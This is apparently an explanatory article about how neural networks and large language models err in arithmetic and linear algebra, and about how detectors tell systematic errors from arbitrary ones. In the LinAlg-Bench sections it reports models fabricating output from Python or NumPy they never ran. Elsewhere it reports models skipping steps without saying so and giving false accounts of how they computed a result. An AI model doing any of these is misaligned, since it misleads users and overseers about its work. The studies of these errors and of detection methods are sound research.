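In most even bases, the same mistake appears in a slightly altered form. These networks have learned that every answer ends in an odd digit, so they output an odd number very close to two or four times the correct one. The base-26 network, for example, typically misses the exact multiple by 1, 13 or 169. Over a fifth of its errors also lack the last digit, which divides them by about 26. For these networks, the rule only narrows the output to a few candidates.

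The remaining errors mostly involve a *k* that is too large for the network. It then uses the largest *k* that it has learned, followed by a single halving. For 47, the correct chain is

47 → 71 → 107 → 161 → 242 → 121

with *k* = 4. A network limited to *k* = 3, like the one in base 19, would stop at 161 and halve it, giving 80.5. That isn't a whole number, so the output can match the rule only approximately. It is about two thirds of the correct 121. In base 19, this rule accounts for 90% of the errors that are not exact powers of two.

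### Common divisors that are not the greatest

An earlier paper, *Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023), found the same kind of behaviour in a simpler task. Charton trained transformers on pairs of whole numbers up to a million to predict their greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides both. For example, the GCD of 60 and 90 is 30.

A network that computed the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers written in base 10 was right on 84.7% of random pairs, but it could produce only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100. These were the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. For any other GCD, it gave the largest number on this list that divides the correct answer. For 60 and 90, whose GCD is 30, it would answer 10. For 21 and 35, whose GCD is 7, it would answer 1. Pairs with the same GCD got the same answer in about 99.9% of cases, whether right or wrong.

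The list depends on the base because the last digits of a number in base 10 show whether it is divisible by 2 or 5, but not whether it is divisible by 3 or 7. Some networks learned other small primes when trained for longer in large bases. One network in base 1000 made no progress for about 100 rounds of training, and then its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds. After that, it also got multiples of 3 such as 6 and 15 right, and the rule still held with a longer list.

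These wrong answers can be very far off. For a pair whose GCD is 97, the network answers 1. Its answer is a common divisor but not the greatest one, like 10 for 60 and 90, so checking that it divides both numbers would not expose the mistake.

Predictable mistakes don't by themselves show that a network has learned much arithmetic. About 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, and the network in base 31 scored 61% by answering 1 to nearly everything. Its mistakes are perfectly predictable but show little knowledge of divisibility. The Collatz errors are more impressive because the wrong answer varies with the input and contains the right answer as a factor.

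### Children who follow the wrong rule

Teachers have long known that pupils' wrong answers can follow rules. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy who followed a wrong rule for addition, though his teacher believed for much of a school year that his mistakes were random. Whenever a column came to 10 or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. When he added 2975 and 1828, he got 3191 instead of 4803. In the ones column, for example, 5 + 8 is 13, so he wrote 1. The rule accounts for every digit of his answer, even though the answer was a third too low.

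John Seely Brown and Richard Burton called such faults "bugs" in 1978, by analogy with faulty computer programs. A bug is a small change to the correct procedure. VanLehn's *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (1987) explains that if a pupil makes no careless slips, the altered procedure reproduces the pupil's answers to a whole test digit for digit. Researchers found 76 bugs in subtraction alone. Brown and VanLehn's *Repair Theory* (1980) calls errors systematic if some procedure produces them, which is much the same standard that we have applied to networks.

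One bug shows how correct examples can lead to a wrong rule. Some pupils always borrow from the leftmost column, so for 365 − 109 they get 166 instead of 256. VanLehn points out that the textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the leftmost column is also the one next to the units, so the examples fit both the pupils' rule and the correct one.

The networks' training data, by contrast, did include cases that contradict the wrong rule. Inputs like 53, with *k* = 1 and *k′* = 4, make up one in 32 odd numbers, so the base-27 network was trained on roughly nine million of them with the correct result. It still had not learned to recognise the binary ending that distinguishes these inputs.

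Children are also less consistent. VanLehn reports that pupils sometimes switch from one bug to another in the middle of a test, and that they make slips, such as 7 − 3 = 5, which follow no faulty procedure. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs that diagnose subtraction errors had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. That figure is a share of children, not of errors, so we can't compare it directly with the networks' results.

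### What the rules leave out

There is strong evidence that the mistakes are not random, but the share left unexplained is uncertain. Charton and Narayanan say in one place that they can explain over 90% of errors and in another that they can explain 97% on average. For inputs where *k* is too large, they report explaining between 80% and 95%, depending on the base.

Charton and Narayanan give the most detail for base 26, where 1,545 test inputs had a *k* above the network's limit of 6, and the network got all of them wrong. Most of these outputs fit the rule, with *k* = 6 and *k′* = 1, but 289 did not. They match 87 of the 289 to other wrong loop lengths. They say the other 202, about 2% of the network's 10,675 errors, also reflect wrong lengths, but they don't list them. Another 2.5% of errors, on inputs with a smaller *k* but too large a *k′*, don't fit the pattern of multiples. In base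 24, 18 answers were more than 3% off, but they don't report by how much. Some of these remaining errors could be absurd outputs, but there are few of them.

### Is training on a single task the reason?

Charton and Narayanan suggest that language models hallucinate because they learn what is plausible, which is often a poor guide to the truth, whereas their own networks learn only from true statements about one calculation. In the lecture slides *Mathematical Discovery*, Charton is more cautious and only asks, "Because of supervision?"

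Training on true statements can't be enough to prevent false answers. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues assumes error-free training data and still predicts that a model will give false birthdays. A small network trained only on names and correct birthdays would have a single task and no false examples, but its answer for a new name would be arbitrary.

Charton's GCD experiments provide more direct evidence. In one, the task and the type of network stayed the same, but the training examples, all still correct, included every GCD from 1 to 100 equally often. The base-10 network still grouped pairs by whether 2, 4, 5 and so on divided both numbers, but its answer for a given group now changed from one round of training to the next. Over five successive rounds, its most common answer for pairs with a GCD of 1 was 1, then 19, 73, 7 and 13. Overall accuracy fell from 81% to 6% in a single round,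 although the number of GCDs that the network got right stayed the same.

In base 1000, the rules eventually broke down completely. At one stage, pairs with a GCD of 1 received 18 different answers, including 41 and 83, and none accounted for more than 13% of cases. The answers were still somewhat related to the question, since they avoided the small factors that the network could detect. But no known rule determines which pairs get 41 and which get 83, and neither number divides both members of such a pair. This is close to what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation, a wrong answer that is also arbitrary.

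Charton attributes a network's choice among GCDs it can't tell apart to how common each one is. Among random pairs, small GCDs are much more common than large ones, so the smallest GCD in such a group is the best guess. If all GCDs are equally common, no guess within the group is better than another, and the choice depends on small accidents of training.

The Collatz errors fit the same explanation. For *k* = 1, the base-27 network in effect sorts inputs into those with *k′* = 1, those with *k′* = 2, and the rest. Half of the rest have *k′* = 3, so 3 is the best single guess for that group, and the network predicts 3 for all of them. When Charton and Narayanan made different values of *k* equally common in training, accuracy in odd bases fell to about 1% or less. They report only accuracy for those networks, so we don't know whether the errors became arbitrary.

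The regular errors therefore seem to depend on how common each answer is and on what the network can tell apart, at least as much as on having a single task. They don't depend on the transformer design, since Charton got broadly similar GCD results with two older types of network. Training on one task may still help, for instance by keeping irrelevant material out of the answers. Measuring that effect would require giving the same calculations to a general language model and analysing its errors in the same way, which neither study did.

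## What do language models do when a calculation is too long for them?

Unlike Charton's small networks, a general language model can write out its working, remark on how hard the problem is, or state that it used a calculator. Its failures are therefore more varied. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq, 2026) sorts 1,156 such failures by type.

Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each attempted the same 660 problems once between December 2025 and May 2026. The problems were about matrices of whole numbers, divided equally among 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5. The models had no tools and were told to show every step and give a final answer. They ran at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable next token.

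Seven of the nine tasks are fairly short, such as adding up the diagonal or multiplying two matrices. The models got about 93% of these right even for 5×5 matrices. Determinants take longer. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. A common method for larger matrices expands the determinant into smaller ones, with alternating plus and minus signs, so a 5×5 determinant turns into 60 determinants of size 2×2. The models failed on 1.4% of 3×3 determinants, 20.2% of 4×4 and 53.0% of 5×5.

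Finding eigenvalues takes even longer. The usual method is to subtract an unknown, λ, from each number on the diagonal, work out the determinant, and find the values of λ that make it zero. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), this gives (2 − λ)² − 1 = 0, so λ is 3 or 1. For a 5×5 matrix, λ appears throughout the expansion of the determinant, and the result is a fifth-degree equation. The ten models solved only four of 300 such problems between them. DeepSeek-V3 solved three and OpenAI's o1 solved one.

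### Sorting failures by the first error

Agarwal and colleagues labelled each failure by the first step that went wrong. They called a value of the right size with the wrong sign a sign error, and a value of the wrong size an arithmetic error. Other labels cover misread matrices, copying mistakes, wrong methods and responses that end early. They used "hallucination" for cases where the model abandoned the calculation or invented a result instead of working it out.

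Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned the labels, and a second call to the same model checked them. The researchers then labelled 593 responses by hand, and the automatic labels agreed with theirs in 92.6% of cases. Agreement was 100% for 3×3 matrices, 96.7% for 4×4 and 89.7% for 5×5. This is good agreement, but the researchers had also designed the categories, so outsiders might have labelled the responses differently.

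Gemini, the judge, was also one of the ten models in the test. Gemini and o1 both solved every 5×5 problem except the eigenvalue problems, where Gemini failed all 30 and o1 failed 29. Gemini gave o1 26 hallucination labels and itself only nine. The two models may have failed in different ways, but ruling out favouritism would require an independent judge.

As the matrices grew from 3×3 to 5×5, sign errors fell from 33.0% of failures to 17.2%, while hallucinations rose from 17.0% to 47.1%. Agarwal and colleagues see a sharp threshold at 4×4, where models stop making mistakes within a calculation and start abandoning it. However, the falling percentage hides a rising number of sign errors, from 33 to 114, because the total number of failures rose from 100 to 662. Their counts also show that the change depends on the task:

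| Failures labelled "hallucination" | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinants | 0 of 7 | 0 of 101 | 72 of 265 (27%) |
| Eigenvalues | 14 of 72 (19%) | 102 of 223 (46%) | 237 of 296 (80%) |

Most of the increase comes from eigenvalues. No 4×4 determinant received the hallucination label, and even among 5×5 determinants, sign errors were more common. Models therefore seem to hallucinate when a particular calculation becomes long enough, and there is no single matrix size at which this starts.

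### Results from software that never ran

For eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, 205 of the 237 hallucinations follow the same pattern. The model identifies the task, sets up the right equation and writes that the calculation is complex. It then reports eigenvalues as if they came from a program such as Python or WolframAlpha, which it could not use.

Three models answered as if they had run software, each in a different way. GPT-5.2 wrote valid Python code, followed by the code's supposed output. Llama 3.3 repeated the instruction not to use tools, then wrote that it was using NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. GPT-4o wrote "Let's assume we use a computational tool" and went straight to a list of values. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this behavior comes from training text in which people solve hard problems by writing code. A model that imitates such text can write both the code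 and its output without running anything.

Models also invent results in ordinary use. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations and found several in which the model presented made-up output as the result of running code. Some users challenged this kind of fabrication, while others did not comment on it.

The software around a model can also contribute. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that required tools. The share of wrong runs with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5% across models. Commercial models produced 469 wrong runs without a tool call, and in 462 of these the model had requested the tool and given a final answer in the same response. The software stopped as soon as it found a final answer, so the tool never ran. One model made tool calls in 61% of its runs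 with this software but in 93.5% with a different interface. GPT-4o had a 0% fabrication rate in this test, although it regularly invented tool results in LinAlg-Bench.

LinAlg-Bench's instructions required a final answer and didn't mention the option of declining, which may also have encouraged the models to make things up. This doesn't excuse a false statement about NumPy, but it means the test can't show how often the models would have admitted they couldn't do the calculation if the instructions had allowed it.

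### Abandonment and invention under one label

Agarwal and colleagues divide their hallucinations into "abandonment", which makes up about 89% of those at 5×5, and "fabrication". Confusingly, they count invented results from software that was never run as abandonment, and reserve "fabrication" for responses in which the model keeps working but makes something up. For example, DeepSeek-V3 correctly computed an entry as −10 and then treated it as zero, which let it skip part of the expansion.

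Abandonment also includes skipped steps. In one eigenvalue problem, GPT-5.2 wrote "Expanding gives" and stated a polynomial containing 77λ³, where the correct term was 99λ³. It didn't show the expansion or mention any difficulty. This gives a reader less warning than GPT-4o's "Let's assume", which at least hints that the model used no tool. Kim and colleagues, who reserve "hallucination" for errors that a model states without expressing doubt, might classify these two responses differently.

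LinAlg-Bench has no label for abstention. If a model had replied that the problem was too long to work out by hand, the rules would have classed the response as incomplete or as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, and under that definition nearly all of the 1,156 failures would be hallucinations, including the sign errors. The rise from 17.0% to 47.1% is therefore a change in the kinds of errors the models made, and does not measure how often they gave plausible false answers.

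Charton's question is whether the invented numbers are related to the correct ones. Agarwal and colleagues looked into this for only 20 responses, all of them unexplained guesses at the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. They checked three properties that every correct answer has:

| Property of the correct eigenvalues | Guesses that had it |
|---|---|
| None is larger in size than the square root of the sum of the squared entries | 17 of 20 |
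| Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal | 9 of 20 |
| Their product equals the determinant | 1 of 20 |

The first property is easy to satisfy. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the limit is about 3.2, so even a guess of 0 and 0 would pass. Matching the sum of the diagonal is better evidence that a guess depends on the matrix, because a random number would rarely match. But that sum takes only four additions for a 5×5 matrix. The product of the guessed values should equal the determinant, which is harder to compute, and it almost never did.

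Twenty cases are also very few. If they were a random sample, nine matches would be compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 68%. Gemini's invented answers matched the diagonal sum in five out of seven cases, so if those seven are among the 20, the other models' answers matched it in only four out of 13. The models do seem to use the matrix for some guesses, but it is unclear whether they also do so for the much larger group of answers attributed to software.

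### How a language model adds two numbers

The way a model does a short calculation without written working may help show where wrong numbers come from. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths that work in parallel. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to estimate a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

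This mechanism would lead to near misses. If the estimate were 88 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85. That answer would be wrong by ten but would still have the right last digit and roughly the right size. An absurd answer would require a much larger error in the first path.

Kantamneni and Tegmark give a related account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, based on three mid-sized models. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a corkscrew. According to a summary by the research institute IAIFI, the position along the helix reflects the size of the number, while its rotations repeat at fixed intervals. A rotation that repeats every ten numbers tracks the last digit, and one that repeats every two tracks whether the number is odd or even. The models add two numbers by combining their helices. This account therefore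 also partly separates a number's size from its last digit.

When a language model gets a multiplication wrong, its answer is often close to the correct one and ends in the right digit, but has mistakes in the middle. In examples from *Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave 299 × 89 as 26,911 instead of 26,611, and 378 × 64 as 24,072 instead of 24,192. Both answers are within about 1% of the correct value.

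Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 products without written working. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. It might write 6 instead of 8, but rarely 7. This would make sense if the model represented odd and even separately from the exact digit, as in the helix account. But the pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, which were also far less accurate. Bolton and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the internal representation causes these errors.

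*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that as Qwen2.5 models get larger, more of their wrong answers to multiplication problems are off by a multiple of ten, up to 100. The paper treats this as indirect evidence that the larger models use something like long multiplication, since people make such errors when they carry incorrectly. But a slightly wrong estimate combined with a correct last digit would also be off by a multiple of ten, so these errors don't show which method a model uses.

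### False accounts of the method

When asked how it had reached 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had reached 95 by the same two parallel paths as before. Their explanation is that the model learns to describe addition from explanations people have written, but learns to add through training that rewards correct predictions, so the description need not match the method.

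The account is false even though the sum is right, so false accounts aren't only a symptom of wrong answers. This also differs from inventing a NumPy result or claiming to have used a calculator for the cosine of 23,423, because the model did calculate 36 + 59, though not in the way it described. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also reports that when the user gives a hint about the answer to a hard problem, the model sometimes works backwards and writes steps that lead to that answer. In that case, the working doesn't explain where the answer came from, even though it appears first.

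These findings come from a small number of traced examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only part of what happens in the model. How a model adds two-digit numbers may also be a poor guide to how it handles a page of algebra.

### Why length is a problem

Language models can do only short calculations without writing out the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models can multiply three-digit numbers this way with over 90% accuracy, but even the leading ones cannot multiply five-digit numbers. Writing out the steps breaks a long calculation into short ones, but an error in one step can affect the rest. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 and correctly found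 the two parts, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. The answer is a near miss, off by less than 1%, and the written steps show that the error occurred in the addition.

Agarwal and colleagues compare the difficulty to limited working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes research linking such limits to the attention mechanism, which spreads attention too widely in complex tasks. The comparison with human memory is loose, because a model's earlier steps remain in the text and the difficulty is using the right ones correctly.

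Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the number of operations caused the failures. They gave five models 5×5 determinants that the models had previously failed to compute, and told them to use Gaussian elimination, which needs far fewer operations. The models solved only nine of the 174 problems. The errors usually began within the first four row operations, when fractions such as 17/3 appeared, and every later row depended on the exact values of those fractions.

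Limits on response length may have contributed to the failures. Most models in LinAlg-Bench could write at most 8,192 tokens per response. DeepSeek-V3, which gave three of the four correct answers to eigenvalue problems, could write twice as many. But GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B also had the higher limit and solved none of these problems.

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives better evidence that the difficulty lies in keeping track. The study used a small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, that failed in all 20 attempts to add two ten-digit numbers on its own. Mohsenvand trained the model to carry out single steps of school arithmetic and let ordinary software store the digits. At each step, the model sees only three cells, such as two digits and a carry. There are 2,446 possible views, and Mohsenvand checked that the model handles all of them correctly. If the surrounding software is also correct,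 the system gets every sum right, however long. Mohsenvand proved that correct single steps lead to correct whole calculations in this way, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

Training also mattered, because the original model got only 12 of the 2,446 views right. After training, the same small model added 1,000-digit numbers without error, so a long calculation doesn't require a large model if something else keeps track of the current step.

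### Long calculations in late 2026

Newer models have since replaced those in LinAlg-Bench, and what counts as too long has changed quickly. *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026) tested 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on addition. Most already made a noticeable number of errors with 20-digit numbers. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed accurate as the numbers grew.

On October 31, 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten language models 220 problems: sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens, including their reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. All three got every product right, and every sum of up to 100 digits. They failed only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits:

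| Correct out of 20 | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18 | 9 |

The seven errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were all finished answers, well within the token limit, and looked just like correct ones. They had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. The number of wrong digits doesn't measure how far off an answer was, since one wrong digit at the front of a sum matters more than hundreds at the end. Gemini ran out of tokens in nine of its 13 failures, and most of the weaker models ran out in most of theirs. Running out of tokens can't mislead anyone the way a finished wrong answer can.

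Mohsenvand also proved that when a model can read its own earlier steps, as ordinary language models do, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers on longer problems. A perfect score on 100-digit sums is therefore good evidence about sums of that length, but the model may still fail on 300-digit sums.

The accuracy figures in LinAlg-Bench are probably out of date, since the leading models now handle far longer arithmetic. It is less clear whether the invented tool results have disappeared. Mohsenvand's problems involved no eigenvalues, and the paper doesn't report whether any wrong answers included a false claim of having used a calculator.

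A real calculator removes the arithmetic errors, but the model still has to use it at the right moment and enter the right calculation. When Mohsenvand gave the original small model four examples of how to call the arithmetic system, it called the system in 81% of the cases that needed it. Further training raised this to 99%, and the model then wrote the correct calculation for 93% of a set of word problems. But on 1,069 other school problems, the trained model got 49.1% right, compared with 54.9% for the original model without the system. The trained model called the system on 619 problems and answered the other 450 directly, and it did worse than the original model on both groups. Mohsenvand therefore attributes the lower score to reasoning over several steps, not to the arithmetic system.

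## How can a plausible wrong answer be told from a nonsensical one?

The eigenvalues a model invents may be close to the correct ones or unrelated to the matrix. Several tests help tell these cases apart, but each misses some kinds of error.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) has eigenvalues 3.618 and 1.382, to three decimal places. The table compares four possible answers to the problem of finding them. The relative error is Charton's measure from the matrix experiments, which is the sum of the differences from the correct values divided by the sum of the correct values.

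| Answer | Relative error | Sum (correct: 5) | Product (correct: 5) | Both values within √15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.6, 1.4) | 0.7% | 5 | 5.04 | Yes |
| (3, 2) | 25% | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| (0, 0) | 100% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (40, −7) | 895% | 33 | −280 | No |

The last three columns cover necessary conditions for a correct answer. The eigenvalues must add up to the diagonal sum (2 + 3) and multiply to the determinant (2 × 3 − 1 × 1), and neither can be larger in size than the square root of the sum of the squared entries (√15, or about 3.87).

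### What distance and necessary conditions miss

Distance identifies near misses well. With a tolerance of 5%, (3.6, 1.4) counts as correct. But we need the correct answer to calculate the distance, and we have to pair the values by size first. Otherwise (1.4, 3.6) would be 89% off. Distance is also a poor guide to other errors. For example, (−3.618, −1.382) is 200% off, twice as far as (0, 0), although only its signs are wrong.

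We can check necessary conditions without knowing the correct answer, but some of them are very weak. The size bound rules out only (40, −7). The answer (3, 2) passes both the bound and the sum, though it is 25% off. The answer (0, 0) passes the bound, though it contains no information about the matrix. Checking the product rules out both, but an exact check would also reject (3.6, 1.4), so it needs a tolerance too.

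For a 2×2 matrix, the sum and product of the eigenvalues determine them, so an answer that gets both exactly right is correct. This is not true for larger matrices. A 3×3 matrix with 9, 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has those numbers as its eigenvalues. The answer (6, 6, 1) has the same sum, 13, and the same product, 36, and it satisfies the size bound, but it is 62% off.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that a benchmark based only on necessary conditions would count invented eigenvalues as correct. Whether it would depends on the conditions. A stricter check is to substitute each value into the equation that defines the eigenvalues, here (2 − λ)(3 − λ) − 1 = 0. For 3.6 the left side is −0.04, while for 3 it is −1. The answer (3.618, 3.618) would pass this test although it lacks the other eigenvalue, but it would fail a check of the sum, which is 7.2 instead of 5.

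Some checks can even limit how far an answer is from the correct one without using the correct answer. Suppose a model also gives an eigenvector, (0.53, 0.85), for the value 3.6. Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives (1.91, 3.08), and multiplying the vector by 3.6 gives (1.908, 3.06). The two results differ by a vector of length 0.02. For a symmetric matrix and a vector of length 1, a true eigenvalue must lie within that distance of 3.6.

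### What a guess would score

A pass rate tells us little unless we know how often a guess would pass. For the matrix in the example, we can work this out for three simple ways of guessing:

| Way of guessing | Within √15 | Sum is 5 | Product is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random whole numbers from −10 to 10 | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| Two random whole numbers from 0 to 5 | 44% | 17% | 6% |
| Copying the diagonal | Always | Always | Never |

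The first two rows show that the baseline depends heavily on the range of the guesses. A model that has learned only that eigenvalues in exercises tend to be small would pass the size bound much more often than one that guesses from a wide range.

The answer (3, 2) in the last row is the diagonal of the matrix. Copying the diagonal gives the right sum for every matrix. It also always satisfies the size bound, because the bound is the root of a sum that includes the square of each diagonal entry. Of the 20 invented answers that Agarwal and colleagues checked, 17 satisfied the bound and nine had the right sum, so copying the diagonal would have done better on both tests. These pass rates are not evidence that the models calculated any eigenvalues.

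A better baseline uses the model's own answers. With 20 answers to 20 problems, we can check each answer against the 19 matrices from the other problems, which gives 380 mismatched pairs. This keeps the model's habits, such as a preference for small whole numbers, but removes any connection between an answer and its matrix. If 45% of answers match the diagonal sum of their own matrix and only 3% match that of another, the model has used the matrix. If 85% satisfy the size bound in both cases, the bound can't help us tell whether it has. The problems should be of the same type but not too alike, since mismatched pairs would also pass if their matrices had equal diagonal sums.

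We can use the same comparison to define "absurd" in practice. A group of a model's wrong answers is absurd if we find no relation between them and the questions, meaning that they are no closer to the correct answers than to the answers to other problems, and pass no necessary condition more often than mismatched answers do. We can't judge a single answer this way, because it may be close to the truth by luck. The comparison can also miss a relation that we didn't measure, such as a reversed sign.

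### Whether a rule predicts the error

Copying the diagonal would give the answer (3, 2), but so would rounding the larger eigenvalue, 3.618, down and the smaller one, 1.382, up. We can't choose between the two rules from one error, so we need another matrix. The matrix with rows (2, 3) and (3, 2) has eigenvalues 5 and −1. A model that copies the diagonal would answer (2, 2), while one that rounds would be right.

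To test a rule fairly, we should find it using some of the errors and then use it to predict others. If we try enough rules on the same errors, one will probably fit by accident. Even a rule that looks safe can fit by accident. Agarwal and colleagues' labelling procedure classifies any value with the right size and the wrong sign as a sign error. That is convincing when a model writes −4,718 for 4,718, but an unrelated mistake could easily turn 2 into −2.

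This test finds errors we would misjudge by distance, such as the Collatz answers that were exactly twice the correct value. It misses any error whose rule nobody has thought of, so a failed search doesn't prove that errors are random. A network that answers (0, 0) to everything is also predictable, and only a comparison with mismatched answers shows that it ignores the matrix.

### Measuring the spread of repeated answers

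All of these tests require some way of checking the answer. When there is none, we can still ask the model again and see whether its answer changes. Farquhar and colleagues use this idea to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are arbitrary. Their measure, semantic entropy, works in three steps:

1. Ask the same question several times, letting the software draw each answer at random from the model's probabilities. In their main experiments they used ten answers.
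2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model, GPT-3.5, makes this judgement.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The formula for the last step is

semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls into group *c*, and the sum runs over all groups. The standard version estimates *P*(*c*) from the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers. A simpler version, which performed about equally well, uses the share of answers in each group. It therefore also works for models that don't reveal their probabilities. For the eigenvalue question, the simpler version gives these results:

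| Ten answers | Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.618 and 1.382, in ten different wordings | 10 | 0 |
| Six correct, three (3, 2), one (4, 1) | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten different pairs of numbers | 1 each | 2.30 |
| (3, 2) every time | 10 | 0 |

The second result is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. This score applies to the whole question, so the six correct answers get the same score as the four wrong ones. A system can use it to decline high-entropy questions, but not to choose the right answer among the ten.

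In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its own answer was true averaged 0.70, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity averaged 0.69. They also adapted the method to 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, turning each claim into questions and asking them repeatedly. Semantic entropy again did better than asking the model to check itself.

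The result depends on grouping the answers well. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others, the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged them. In mathematics, the same could happen with 3.618, 3.62 and (5 + √5)/2. A program that compares numbers would handle these better than a judge that compares sentences.

### Errors that repeat

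The first and last rows of the entropy table have the same score, although one set of answers is correct and the other is wrong. A model that follows a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time, which looks like confidence. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help with systematic errors.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this weakness on trivia and science questions. It called a model's most probable answer a consistent error if it was wrong and 15 randomly drawn answers all had the same meaning. Across four models, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for consistent errors. The low scores follow largely from the definition, because consistent errors have almost no spread. Correct answers sometimes vary more, so the wrong answers can look more certain than the correct ones,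 which explains the scores below 0.5.

The results for other methods are less obvious in advance. A classifier that reads the model's internal activity scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on varying errors but only between 0.75 and 0.86 on consistent ones. Adding a classifier that reads a second model's activity raised the scores on consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. Tan and colleagues explain that this helps because models rarely share such errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. This may not hold for calculations, since Collatz networks trained separately in different bases often failed on the same inputs.

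Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied when a question was repeated, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated questioning may therefore catch a smaller share of larger models' errors.

Kim and colleagues found that rewording a question corrects some repeated errors, but that existing detectors mostly respond to openly expressed doubt. Seven detectors based on uncertainty gave an average score of 0.61 to questions on which the model openly expressed doubt, 0.54 to persistent errors and 0.43 to errors that some wording corrected. When the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of all wrong responses, and the detectors missed half of those that remained.

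In mathematics we can change more than the wording of a question. The matrix with rows (0, −5) and (1, 5) has the same eigenvalues as the one in the example, because its diagonal sum and determinant are also 5. A model that copies the diagonal would answer (5, 0) here and (3, 2) before, and the contradiction shows that it is wrong at least once. This check works only if the faulty rule gives a different result for the new question. Reordering the original matrix into rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) also preserves the eigenvalues, but the diagonal still contains 3 and 2, so we would not notice the error.

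### How detectors perform on mathematics

Most published detectors are meant to separate right answers from wrong ones, and studies of them often call every wrong answer a hallucination. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 of them under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini deciding which answers were wrong. The table shows average scores on two sets of school word problems, again with 0.5 as chance:

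| Model that answered | Semantic entropy | Word overlap | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy did little better than guessing. Counting how many words the answers had in common worked much better, using the same five repeated answers per question. The answers evidently contained useful information that was lost when they were grouped by meaning.

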